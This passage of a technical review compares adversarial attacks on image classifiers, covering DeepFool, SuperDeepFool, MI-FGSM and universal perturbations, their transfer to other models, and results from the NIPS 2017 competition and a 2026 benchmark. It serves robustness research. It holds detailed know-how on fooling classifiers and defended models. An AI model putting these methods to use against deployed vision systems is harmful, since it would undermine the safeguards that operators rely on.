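The second property of a minimal perturbation is that it meets the decision boundary at a right angle. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between DeepFool's perturbation and the gradient at its end point, which should be 1. It was 0.89 on LeNet, a small network, but only 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on WRN-28-10, a wide residual network. On the last two, the perturbation and the gradient were 82 and 78 degrees apart.

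If the boundary were flat, a cosine of 0.21 between a perturbation and the boundary's normal would make the perturbation almost five times as long as necessary. On WRN-28-10, DeepFool's perturbations were only two to three times as long as the shortest that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found. The boundary presumably curves, so the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at one point only roughly indicates how much longer than necessary the perturbation is.

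### SuperDeepFool's projection step

SuperDeepFool corrects the direction by alternating between DeepFool and a projection. Starting from the original image x₀ with label k₀, it works as follows:

1. Run DeepFool from the current image until the label changes. Call the result x̃ and its label k.
2. Compute the gradient difference at x̃, w = ∇fₖ(x̃) − ∇f_k₀(x̃), which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes if x̃ lies on it.
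3. Keep only the part of the total perturbation that is parallel to w: x = x₀ + ((x̃ − x₀) · w / ‖w‖₂²) · w
4. If the network still gives x the original label, go back to step 1. Otherwise, return x.

If the boundary is flat, the projection in step 3 turns any perturbation that ends on it into the shortest one. In the previous section's example, f(x) = x₁² + x₂, the boundary is curved. The projection shortens DeepFool's perturbation from 1.43 to 0.96 but leaves the point off the boundary, at (1.04, 0.04), where f is 1.11. DeepFool then moves the point to (0.50, −0.25), which is on the boundary, and the length rises to 1.35. A second round gives a slightly longer perturbation, 1.36.

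Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues acknowledge that they have no convergence guarantee for the combined algorithm, only for its two parts separately.

They also tried fixed schedules, with m DeepFool steps followed by n projections. On a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Method | Median ℓ2 norm | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.15 | 14 |
| 1 DeepFool step, 1 projection | 0.13 | 22 |
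| 1 DeepFool step, 3 projections | 0.14 | 26 |
| 3 DeepFool steps, 1 projection | 0.11 | 30 |
| DeepFool until the label changes, 1 projection | 0.10 | 32 |

The last schedule became the standard version of SuperDeepFool. It reduced the median by a third but used a little more than twice as many gradients. Repeating the projection made the result worse, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues speculate that the extra projections undo DeepFool's progress toward the boundary.

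On an ordinary network, a better direction seems to matter more than the line search. On WRN-28-10, the line search alone reduced DeepFool's perturbations from 0.19 to 0.16, while SuperDeepFool reached 0.10 without a line search and 0.09 with one. The line search accounted for more of the improvement on the adversarially trained networks. On one of them, it reduced DeepFool's perturbations from 1.36 to 1.13, close to SuperDeepFool's 1.09.

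### ImageNet results

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared seven attacks on two ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet, one trained normally and one adversarially. ALMA, FMN and DDN are minimum-norm attacks that appeared after DeepFool.

| Attack | Normal network: median ℓ2 | Gradients | Adversarially trained network: median ℓ2 | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.31 | 23 | 1.36 | 34 |
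| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 37 | 0.80 | 49 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 100 | 0.85 | 100 |
| FAB | 0.10 | 900 | 0.81 | 900 |
| FMN | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.82 | 1,000 |
| DDN | 0.17 | 1,000 | 1.10 | 1,000 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.21 | 82,667 | 1.17 | 52,000 |

On the normal network, four different attacks all find perturbations with a median length of about 0.1, so DeepFool's median of 0.31 looks about three times as long as necessary. SuperDeepFool's perturbations are barely smaller than those of ALMA, FAB and FMN, but it needs far fewer gradient computations.

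The DeepFool figure of 0.31 for the normal network is hard to reconcile with Brendel and colleagues' results, though. Assuming the usual 224 × 224 input, their medians on ResNet-50 convert to ℓ2 norms of about 0.11 for DeepFool and 0.18 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The Carlini and Wagner number is close to the 0.21 in the table, but the DeepFool number is only about a third of 0.31. The two papers used different weights and images, but that should have affected both attacks.

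DeepFool's results also vary within the SuperDeepFool paper. On a normally trained WRN-28-10, its median perturbation size is 0.26 in one table and 0.19 (without a line search) in another, while SuperDeepFool's stays between 0.09 and 0.10. The threefold improvement on ImageNet may therefore be partly due to how DeepFool was implemented or configured. A weak DeepFool run could also have exaggerated the gain on CIFAR-10.

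### Comparison with the exact minimum

Attacks can agree with each other and still miss the smallest perturbation, because they all follow gradients and could fail in the same way. A solver can calculate the true minimum distance for very small networks. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) did this in the ℓ∞ norm for about 2,200 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, on networks with roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters.

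For each image, the paper took the smallest perturbation found by any of six attacks, including DeepFool, or by random noise. On average, it was 4.1% longer than the true minimum on MNIST and 2.2% longer on CIFAR-10, excluding the 12% and 16% of cases in which the solver could not establish the minimum. These averages are for the whole pool of attacks, not for DeepFool alone. The paper reports that DeepFool is not the strongest attack but gives adequate results with very few calls to the model. The solver was already slow on these small networks, so nobody can run the same check on an ImageNet network of ordinary size.

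### Momentum and other changes to DeepFool

Mikołajczyk and colleagues added momentum to DeepFool. Each move became the usual projection plus a fraction β of the previous move. They also tested dividing every projection by 1.3 to shorten the steps, and adding a refinement stage after the label changes. This stage repeatedly halves the last move, stepping back if the new label persists and forward if the original label returns. It is a line search restricted to the last move and needs no further gradients.

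Most of their experiments fed raw pixel values to networks that expect standardised ones, so the absolute sizes mean little. They did run one comparison with standardised images, on ResNet-50 and Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of 64 × 64 images:

| Version | Change in mean relative ℓ2 norm | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original DeepFool | – | 2.58 |
| Momentum, β = 0.3 | +17% | 2.29 |
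| Shorter steps | −9% | 3.19 |
| Original with refinement | −11% | 41.56 |

Most of the steps in the last row only test the label, but they still raised the time per image from 172 to 376 ms.

With momentum, the search reached the boundary slightly sooner but overshot it by more. Overshooting is a disadvantage when searching for the smallest perturbation, but in MI-FGSM the budget limits the perturbation, and extra movement within it may help.

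*Tailoring Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Targeted Class Manipulation* (2023) modifies DeepFool to reach a chosen class with a chosen level of confidence, which generally takes a larger perturbation. *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) builds its ensembles from seven minimum-norm attacks, which don't include DeepFool or SuperDeepFool. But one of the seven, a minimum-norm version of PGD, sets its initial search radius with a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, much like DeepFool's first step.

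### Fine-tuning and the measurement of robustness

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used DeepFool to train networks. They trained three copies of each of the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs (passes through the training set). One copy trained only on images perturbed by DeepFool, another only on images perturbed by FGSM, and the third on the original images.

According to DeepFool's own measurements, training on its images increased the average distance to the boundary by about 50% on the MNIST networks and about 40% on Network in Network. Training on FGSM's images sometimes reduced the distance. The error rates on unperturbed test images also differed:

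| Network | Trained on original images | Trained on DeepFool images | Trained on FGSM images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected network (MNIST) | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that FGSM's perturbations were too large. To test this, they doubled and tripled DeepFool's perturbations before training, which made the network less robust. They also show an MNIST digit 1 that starts to look like a 7 when they enlarge its perturbation, so training a network to call such an image a 1 teaches it the wrong label.

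This supports their explanation but also limits what the experiment proves about FGSM, because the FGSM images came from the ε that fooled 90% of the dataset, and a smaller ε might have done less harm. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier reduced their MNIST error from 0.94% to 0.84% by including FGSM examples in the training loss alongside the original images.

The larger problem is that the experiment used DeepFool both to generate the training images and to measure the improvement. DeepFool's perturbations give only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. Training could raise that bound by moving the boundary farther away, or by changing the gradients so that DeepFool finds a less direct path to it. Tramèr and colleagues found the second effect in networks trained against one-step attacks.

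Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues raised a similar objection to measuring robustness with FGSM. In a further test on Network in Network, FGSM exaggerated the benefit of training and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected. Later measurements suggest that DeepFool can mislead in the same way. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. When they measured the median distance with DeepFool, it rose from 0.40 without max-pooling to 0.90 with it. With SuperDeepFool, it rose from 0.16 to 0.21, and the four other attacks also gave much smaller increases than DeepFool did.

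The error can be larger on a defended network. On an MNIST network trained for robustness, DeepFool's median perturbation was 5.31, compared with 1.37 for SuperDeepFool and 1.26 for ALMA, and DeepFool failed to fool the network on 6.6% of the images. Some or even all of the reported 40% and 50% gains from fine-tuning could therefore be measurement error.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues avoided this problem in their training experiment by measuring the result with several attacks. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on SuperDeepFool's examples and compared it with an earlier network trained on DDN's. The median distance was 1.01 for the new network and 0.73 for the earlier one when measured with SuperDeepFool, and 1.02 and 0.73 with DDN, but it was 1.43 for both with FMN. Under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks, robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 was 68.1% for the new network and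 67.5% for the earlier one.

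## Experiments on whether MI-FGSM's examples fool other models

### The 2017 experiment

Dong and colleagues tested MI-FGSM in 2017 on seven ImageNet classifiers. Four had ordinary training: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152. The other three, two versions of Inception v3 and one of Inception-ResNet v2, had ensemble adversarial training, a method of Tramèr and colleagues that adds adversarial examples made on other networks to the training data. The test used 1,000 validation images that all seven models classify correctly, so the models' ordinary mistakes do not count as successes. The settings were ε = 16, ten steps and μ = 1. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the success rates were:

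| Tested model | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (the surrogate itself) | 72.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training, first version | 11.3% | 7.5% | 15.1% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training, second version | 10.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% |
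| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial training | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

Each of the other three ordinary networks also served as the surrogate. Over the twelve pairs of different ordinary networks, the average success rate was 29% for FGSM, 24% for I-FGSM and 52% for MI-FGSM. On the adversarially trained victims, the averages were 11% for FGSM, 7% for I-FGSM and 17% for MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM had the highest rate in every pair. With 1,000 images, the sampling error on a rate near 50% is about three percentage points either way, far too small to explain the gap on the ordinary networks.

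I-FGSM sometimes transferred better than FGSM. Its images generated on Inception v4 fooled Inception v3 in 35.8% of cases, compared with 32.7% for FGSM, and the result was similar for images generated on Inception-ResNet v2.

Yin and colleagues repeated the test with their own selection of 1,000 images. Examples made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 32.1% of the time with FGSM, 27.5% with I-FGSM, 54.3% with MI-FGSM and only 18.9% with PGD. A transfer attack normally gets only one attempt, so it cannot benefit from PGD's restarts.

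### Decay factor, steps and budget

To choose μ, Dong and colleagues varied it from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. Transfer to each of the three other ordinary networks rose until μ was about 1, then fell. The fall makes sense because at μ = 2 the first gradient has more than half of the total weight, which makes the attack more like FGSM.

They also varied the number of steps, T, from 1 to 10. As T rose, I-FGSM's examples gradually fooled other models less often, while MI-FGSM's success rate on those models stayed high. They took this as evidence that I-FGSM overfits the surrogate. Yin and colleagues went up to 20 steps and reported that transfer declined for all the iterative attacks they plotted, including MI-FGSM, so momentum may only slow the decline.

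Both experiments set the step size to α = ε/T, so more steps also meant shorter steps. In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) kept α fixed to separate the two effects. They attacked ResNet-50 with ε = 16/255, using 1,000 images from the NIPS 2017 competition. I-FGSM's transfer rose with the number of steps and eventually overtook FGSM's. With momentum added, transfer also rose with more steps and overtook FGSM's, then levelled off.

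With 20 steps of 4/255, I-FGSM fooled DenseNet-121 on 75.4% of the images and VGG-16 on 76.4%, but Inception v3 on only 34.8%. The steps add up to five times the budget, so a pixel value can move back and forth several times and still end at the edge of the budget.

This result conflicts with Kurakin and colleagues' earlier suggestion that the stronger an attack is on the surrogate, the less well it transfers. It also conflicts with *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), an earlier comparison of 18 ImageNet models, which found that I-FGSM transferred better with fewer iterations. The experiments with fixed α make it unlikely that extra steps themselves reduce transfer. Much of I-FGSM's weakness in the 2017 test probably came from steps that cancelled each other and left part of the budget unused.

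Finally, Dong and colleagues varied ε from 1 to 40 in steps of 1, attacking Inception v3 and testing the resulting examples on ResNet-152. The success rate on ResNet-152 grew roughly linearly with ε for all three attacks, and fastest for MI-FGSM. On Inception v3 itself, FGSM became less successful at large ε, as one would expect if a single linear approximation breaks down over a long step.

### Several surrogates at once

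Averaging the logits of several surrogates raised transfer a great deal. Dong and colleagues held out one of the four ordinary networks as the victim and attacked the other three together. The last column gives MI-FGSM's success rate with the best single surrogate for the same victim:

| Held-out victim | FGSM, three surrogates | I-FGSM, three surrogates | MI-FGSM, three surrogates | MI-FGSM, best single surrogate |
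|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% | 69.8% |
| Inception v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 62.1% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.8% | 54.4% | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% | 69.6% | 50.6% |

For three of the four victims, I-FGSM with three surrogates did about as well as MI-FGSM with the best single surrogate. Adding surrogates therefore helped about as much as adding momentum, and the two worked well together. An attacker cannot know in advance which single surrogate will be best, so the practical advantage of using several is larger than the table shows.

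Averaging logits gave the best transfer for every victim model. For MI-FGSM, it was 3 to 5 points better than averaging probabilities and 4 to 9 points better than averaging losses.

To attack each model that had undergone ensemble adversarial training, Dong and colleagues used the other six models as surrogates and took 20 steps. MI-FGSM fooled the two versions of Inception v3 on 37.6% and 40.3% of the images, compared with 18.6% and 18.7% for I-FGSM. It fooled Inception-ResNet v2 on 23.3%, compared with 9.9% for I-FGSM.

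The six surrogates included the other two models with ensemble adversarial training, which might have given the attacker an unrealistic advantage. But the attack evidently did not need surrogates with the same defence. When Yin and colleagues used only four ordinary networks and ten steps, MI-FGSM still reached success rates of 49.4%, 43.2% and 25.9% on the same three types of victim.

Targeted attacks transferred much less. Even with six surrogates and ε = 48, three times the usual budget, MI-FGSM got a held-out ordinary network to predict the chosen label for only 11% to 18% of the images, compared with 3% to 9% for I-FGSM. On the adversarially trained models, both attacks had success rates below 1%.

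### Longer perturbations or better directions

Dong and colleagues conceded that momentum might help partly by making perturbations longer in the ℓ2 norm. *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2021) reports that at ε = 16, PGD typically changes pixel values by an RMS amount of about 7 grey levels and PGD with momentum by about 12, out of a maximum of 16. Perturbations with the same ε can therefore differ in ℓ2 length by about 70%.

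In their appendix, Dong and colleagues repeated the 2017 test with their ℓ2 budget of 16√N. When examples made on Inception v3 were tested on Inception v4, the one-step attack succeeded on 41.0% of the images, the iterative attack on 39.9% and the momentum attack on 67.6%. The perturbations probably differed in length, because the budget is only an upper limit and the less steady iterative attack probably used less of it than the momentum attack did.

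The one-step attack is more informative here because its single step uses the whole ℓ2 budget. No momentum perturbation in this test could be longer, yet the momentum attack transferred far better. The original ℓ∞ test gave a similar result. FGSM's perturbations are about as long as the budget allows, but they fooled Inception v4 far less often than MI-FGSM's did. Length therefore cannot be the only factor that affects transfer. Zhang and colleagues use the same reasoning about I-FGSM, which could never overtake FGSM if length were the only factor.

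This doesn't explain why MI-FGSM beats I-FGSM, which also takes many steps but produces shorter perturbations. Chen and colleagues came closest to explaining it. They compared seven ways of updating the image, including plain gradient steps, momentum and variants of Adam, on four surrogate models and nine victim models, all with ε = 16.

In their first experiment, each attack stopped when the surrogate's loss reached the same value. The Adam variants produced the longest perturbations and transferred best. Momentum and a close relative, Nesterov momentum, produced the shortest perturbations and transferred worst, behind plain gradient steps. If momentum found directions that transfer better, one would expect it to do well at equal loss.

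The paper gives the value of that loss as 0.03, but an ordinary cross-entropy of 0.03 would leave the true class with a probability of 97%. The paper presumably scales or defines the loss differently.

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards longer perturbations and again stopped each attack at the same cross-entropy. Transfer improved for every attack on every surrogate. In the third experiment, they tuned the attacks so that all perturbations had an RMS size of 15. The seven methods then transferred almost equally well on each of the four surrogates.

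The third experiment is good evidence that the choice of optimiser matters little for perturbations that nearly fill the budget. It is weaker evidence about ordinary runs, where the two attacks' RMS sizes are about 7 and 12. To reach an RMS size of 15, most pixel values have to change by nearly the maximum allowed, and the tuning that achieves this may also make plain gradient steps steadier. The paper's update rule also has no sign function, so its momentum attack may differ from MI-FGSM.

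Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, found a similar pattern on commercial image classifiers from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They did not test MI-FGSM, but across nine other attacks the correlation between ℓ2 length and the misclassification rate was above 0.8. For the ℓ∞ norm it was at most 0.41.

They then tried perturbations that use no gradients. They randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 grey levels. For each image, they drew random patterns until one fooled the surrogate, up to a limit of 1,000. Google's service misclassified 39.1% of the resulting images, Baidu's 36.7%, Alibaba's 25.4% and Amazon's 16.5%. These perturbations are larger than the usual budget of 16 grey levels and probably quite visible. Still, some of the errors that researchers count as transfer may come simply from adding a lot of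 noise, and a random-sign perturbation of the same length would be a useful control.

A cleaner test of momentum would take finished I-FGSM and MI-FGSM perturbations and change the size of every pixel change to ε, keeping its sign. (Where the change is zero, the sign could be random.) The two sets of perturbations would then have equal ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, apart from clipping at black and white, so any remaining difference in transfer would come from the pattern of signs.

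Another option is to shrink each MI-FGSM perturbation to the length of the I-FGSM perturbation for the same image. If MI-FGSM still fooled other models more often, its directions must be better; otherwise, its advantage probably came from length. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report such a test, so the evidence supports a large role for length but doesn't establish how much direction contributes.

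### How often DeepFool's examples transfer

DeepFool stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary, which should make transfer rare. Suppose that the surrogate is the two-input classifier from earlier sections, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, and that the victim is

g(x) = 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 6

The surrogate f and the victim g both classify (2, 1) as positive, and both boundaries are at distance 1 from it. DeepFool with its 2% overshoot moves the input to (1.388, 0.184), where f is −0.1 but g is still +0.1, so it fools only the surrogate. FGSM with ε = 1 moves the input to (1, 0), where f and g are both −2, so it fools both models.

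If two flat boundaries are equally far away, a perturbation that overshoots the surrogate's boundary by 2% also crosses the other one only if the cosine similarity between their perpendicular directions is above 0.98, which means an angle of less than about 11 degrees. The cosine in the example is 0.96, which is slightly too low. If it were 0.1, the perturbation would have to be ten times as long as the distance to the surrogate's boundary. A fixed-budget attack on ImageNet can often make a perturbation that long, since DeepFool's perturbations can be dozens of times smaller than the usual budget.

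DeepFool also aims at one rival class at a time, unlike MI-FGSM, but this difference probably matters less. Zhang and colleagues ran I-FGSM with a loss from Carlini and Wagner that depends only on the gap between the true class and its highest-scoring rival. The attack ran for all 20 steps, even if the label changed earlier. Its success rates on five victim models were within about two percentage points of those with cross-entropy, so aiming at a single rival did little harm to transfer when the attack used its budget.

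Direct measurements of DeepFool's transfer on ImageNet are scarce. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) built images on Inception v3 and tried them on four other networks. The second column gives the average absolute change per pixel value, apparently in grey levels:

| Attack | Average change | AlexNet | ResNet-34 | DenseNet | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 15.23 | 66.8% | 51.9% | 51.5% | 64.8% |
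| MI-FGSM | 13.54 | 56.4% | 45.4% | 44.8% | 59.9% |
| I-FGSM | 8.85 | 39.9% | 34.4% | 33.7% | 46.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 0.76 | 4.3% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| DeepFool | 0.49 | 30.5% | 16.6% | 10.5% | 16.7% |

DeepFool's images transferred to every network less often than MI-FGSM's, but more often than we would expect from the argument about boundaries. One possible reason is that the 1,000 images were chosen at random, and the description of the test does not mention removing those that the victim networks already misclassified, which would inflate the rates. But this should also have inflated the rates for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which were all below 6% even though it changed the images more on average than DeepFool did. Unless the paper scored the two attacks differently, something else must have helped DeepFool, but we can't tell what from the published numbers.

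In the same test, FGSM's examples fooled each of the four victim models more often than MI-FGSM's did, the reverse of the 2017 result. Among the three fixed-budget attacks, those that made larger changes on average succeeded more often, which fits the explanation based on length.

Mao and colleagues found that DeepFool was among the least transferable of the nine attacks they tested on the commercial services. Their regression for ResNet surrogates implies an average misclassification rate of about 9% for DeepFool and 21% for FGSM. It also implies about 9% for two other attacks designed to find small perturbations, including Carlini and Wagner's. These rates include any photographs that the services would have misclassified without an attack, so the share that DeepFool caused is probably smaller.

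DeepFool did relatively well on a second measure, the share of images for which the service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate. But the services return several labels per image, so the wrong label could appear alongside the correct one.

### Universal perturbations built from DeepFool steps

A single DeepFool perturbation is tailored to one image and one network. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, used DeepFool to build one perturbation that changes the predicted label of most images. The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images:

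1. Add the current v to the next image. If this changes the network's label, leave v as it is and go on to the following image.
2. Otherwise, run DeepFool from the perturbed image to find a small extra change Δv that does change the label.
3. Replace v with v + Δv, and project the result back into the budget.
4. Repeat the pass over the images until v fools a chosen share of them.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 training images, about ten per class, and limited the perturbation to either 10 grey levels in the ℓ∞ norm or 2,000 in the ℓ2 norm. For a 224 × 224 image, the ℓ2 limit corresponds to an RMS change of about 5 grey levels.

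With the ℓ∞ limit, the perturbations changed the labels of 78% to 94% of the validation images on the six networks they were built for. A perturbation built on VGG-19 also changed 54% to 74% of the labels on the other five networks, while one built on GoogLeNet changed 39% to 46%. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* likewise found that VGG models were good surrogates. The average over all 30 pairs of different networks was 52%. This average is not directly comparable with MI-FGSM's success rates, because it counts every changed label, including changes on images that the network had already misclassified.

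Universal perturbations are much longer than ordinary DeepFool perturbations. Going by the paper's estimate of the typical distance to the boundary, a perturbation of length 2,000 is about 40 times as long as necessary for a single image. The extra length makes it far more likely to cross another network's boundary too.

A perturbation's direction also affects how many labels it changes. On CaffeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues scaled several kinds of perturbation to the same ℓ2 lengths and added each to the validation images. At length 2,000, the universal perturbation changed 85% of the labels and a random one changed 10%. A DeepFool perturbation made for one randomly chosen image and the plain sum of the DeepFool perturbations for many images both changed far fewer labels than the universal one. The universal algorithm differs from a plain sum because it computes each new step from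 an image that already contains v, the perturbation built so far, and adds a step only if v doesn't already change that image's label.

This comparison uses perturbations of equal length, a control missing from the comparison of MI-FGSM with I-FGSM, but it tests transfer between images on one network. To explain the result, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the directions of the smallest perturbations that change the label for many images. These directions are perpendicular to the decision boundary, and they lay mostly in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image. A random perturbation of length 2,000 from the 100 most important dimensions changed 38% of the labels on new images, nearly four times as many as an unrestricted random one. The decision boundary therefore has much in common from one image to another. The analysis does not show that different networks share this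 subspace, although the transfer rates suggest that they partly do.

Later tests found less transfer. In *Adversarial Examples*, universal perturbations from Inception v3 fooled the four other networks on 23% to 44% of the images, with an average change of 6 grey levels. They fooled every network more often than DeepFool's examples did, but less often than MI-FGSM's. On the commercial services, the regression by Mao and colleagues implies a misclassification rate of about 14% for universal perturbations, between DeepFool's 9% and FGSM's 21%.

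## Results from a competition and from independent benchmarks

Dong and colleagues chose the victim models for their own experiments, but in a 2017 competition, rival teams built the victim models and tried to make them hard to fool. Two later benchmarks compare many attacks under common settings. One includes MI-FGSM and the other includes DeepFool, but neither tests both.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

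Google Brain organised the competition for NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. The organisers' report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, describes three tracks: untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Teams submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret images, then ran every defence on all the altered images.

The organisers collected new photographs so that nobody could tune a program to a familiar dataset. They labelled the photographs with an ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. For each batch of 100 images, they drew ε at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16. An attack had 500 seconds per batch, and the organisers clipped its output to stay within ε of the original images. Attackers could not query a defence while building an image.

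The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. An untargeted attack earned a point each time a defence mislabelled one of its images, and its score is the share of possible points. The raw scores imply that 105 defences counted, or 525,000 pairs of image and defence for each attack. The five best entries and the organisers' best baseline scored as follows:

| Entry | Average score | Score against the hardest defence | Median seconds per 100 images |
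|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL (MI-FGSM) | 78.2% | 13.6% | 423 |
| Sangxia | 77.7% | 34.1% | 421 |
| Stanford & Sun | 77.4% | 27.2% | 497 |
| iwiwi | 76.9% | 13.5% | 76 |
| toshi_k | 75.6% | 33.2% | 448 |
| FGSM baseline | 34.6% | 1.7% | 17 |

TSAIL, the team of Dong and colleagues, won both attack tracks. Its untargeted attack had the best average over all the defences but did much worse than the runner-up against the defence that resisted it most. An attack can raise its average by fooling weak defences, and the ranking depends on which defences entered.

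TSAIL also won the defence track, with a network that removes adversarial noise before classification. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes this defence, known as HGD. HGD classified 95.3% of the altered images correctly on average, but only 11.8% of those from the most effective attack against it.

### The winning set-ups

For the untargeted track, TSAIL ran MI-FGSM for ten steps with μ = 1 and took a weighted average of the logits of eight surrogates, four with ordinary training and four with some form of adversarial training. Seven surrogates had equal weight, and the eighth, an adversarially trained Inception v3, had a quarter of that weight. The organisers' report lists ResNet-101 among the surrogates, while Dong and colleagues list ResNet-152.

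The targeted entry used a different update:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y*) / std(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y*))

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α · clip(round(gₜ₊₁), −2, 2)

Here std is the standard deviation of the gradient's entries. Each pixel value moves by 0, α or 2α, so a value with a small accumulated gradient stays where it is, whereas the sign function would have moved it by α. The attack used two surrogates and 40 steps at ε = 4, and five surrogates and 20 steps at larger budgets.

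This entry scored 40.2%, against 36.9% for the runner-up and 20.0% for the organisers' best baseline, an iterative attack with 20 steps. The result is poor evidence that targeted attacks transfer, because TSAIL attacked several widely used networks directly and counted on defenders to use them too. It chose this approach after seeing no transfer of targeted examples in its own tests.

Many defenders used networks that TSAIL had also used to build its attacks. The organisers' baseline defence was an Inception-ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training, which had two thirds of the weight in TSAIL's targeted attack at ε = 4. The same network was one of the eight surrogates in TSAIL's untargeted attack. The team in second place in the defence track also used this network, with random resizing and padding in front of it. Part of TSAIL's score in both attack tracks therefore came from networks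 it already had, behind preprocessing it had not seen.

FatFingers, the team in third place in the targeted track, found that averaging the surrogates' losses worked better than averaging their probabilities. Dong and colleagues had found the opposite for untargeted MI-FGSM, and both results make sense. Suppose there are two classes, and one surrogate gives the target class a probability of 0.99 while another gives it 0.01. With averaged losses, the second surrogate has 99 times as much influence on the gradient as the first, so the targeted attack concentrates on the model it has not yet fooled. With averaged probabilities, the two have equal influence. In an untargeted attack, averaging losses instead gives more influence to models that are already wrong.

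### Why the win does not isolate momentum

TSAIL's untargeted score was more than twice that of the FGSM baseline, but momentum was only one of the differences between the two attacks. TSAIL also used ten steps and eight surrogate models, four of them adversarially trained.

The runner-up, Sangxia Huang's attack, had no momentum and finished half a percentage point behind the winner. It ran I-FGSM on seven surrogates. Before each gradient computation, it randomly distorted the image, much as a slight change in camera angle would, and it averaged the gradients over several distortions. Huang also tuned the step sizes and the choice of surrogates at each step by trial and error. He had noticed that undefended networks were usually fooled within three or four steps, so there was little point in attacking them further.

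In Huang's tests at ε = 16, this attack fooled two held-out versions of Inception v3, both trained with ensemble adversarial training, on 62.8% and 58.1% of the images. MI-FGSM with six surrogates had reached about 40% on the same two types of model. The comparison is rough because the images and surrogates differed, but random distortions and tuning were evidently a good substitute for momentum. Nobody entered TSAIL's attack with μ = 0, so the competition did not measure how much momentum contributed to the win.

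Outside the competition, Dong and colleagues compared MI-FGSM with I-FGSM using the same surrogates for both attacks. MI-FGSM fooled held-out defended models about twice as often. When they repeated the test with an ℓ2 budget, momentum raised the success rates on the three defended models from 29.5%, 36.4% and 19.9% to 59.8%, 66.5% and 56.4%. These tests are better evidence for momentum than the two first-place finishes, but the competition also showed that an attack built around MI-FGSM worked against a hundred defences its developers had not chosen.

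### A transfer benchmark from 2026

Wang and colleagues tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions. Attacks that compute gradients on a single convolutional network used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, with ε = 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255. The 1,000 test images appear to be the development set from the 2017 competition.

The other models were three convolutional networks, four vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches) and five defences. The defences included HGD (TSAIL's denoiser), as well as NRP and DiffPure, which both use a generative network to clean the image.

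| Victim | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% | 57.9% |
| MobileNet v2 | 48.2% | 33.6% | 53.4% |
| Inception v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% | 37.4% |
| ViT (transformer) | 11.9% | 7.5% | 14.5% |
| PiT (transformer) | 14.1% | 11.7% | 22.5% |
| Visformer (transformer) | 18.7% | 14.4% | 26.2% |
| Swin (transformer) | 19.4% | 15.7% | 28.1% |
| Adversarially trained network | 40.0% | 39.7% | 40.6% |
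| HGD | 8.8% | 5.9% | 17.9% |
| Randomised smoothing | 26.8% | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| NRP | 53.1% | 42.3% | 58.5% |
| DiffPure | 15.8% | 8.7% | 13.3% |
| Average of these twelve | 28.7% | 21.7% | 33.1% |

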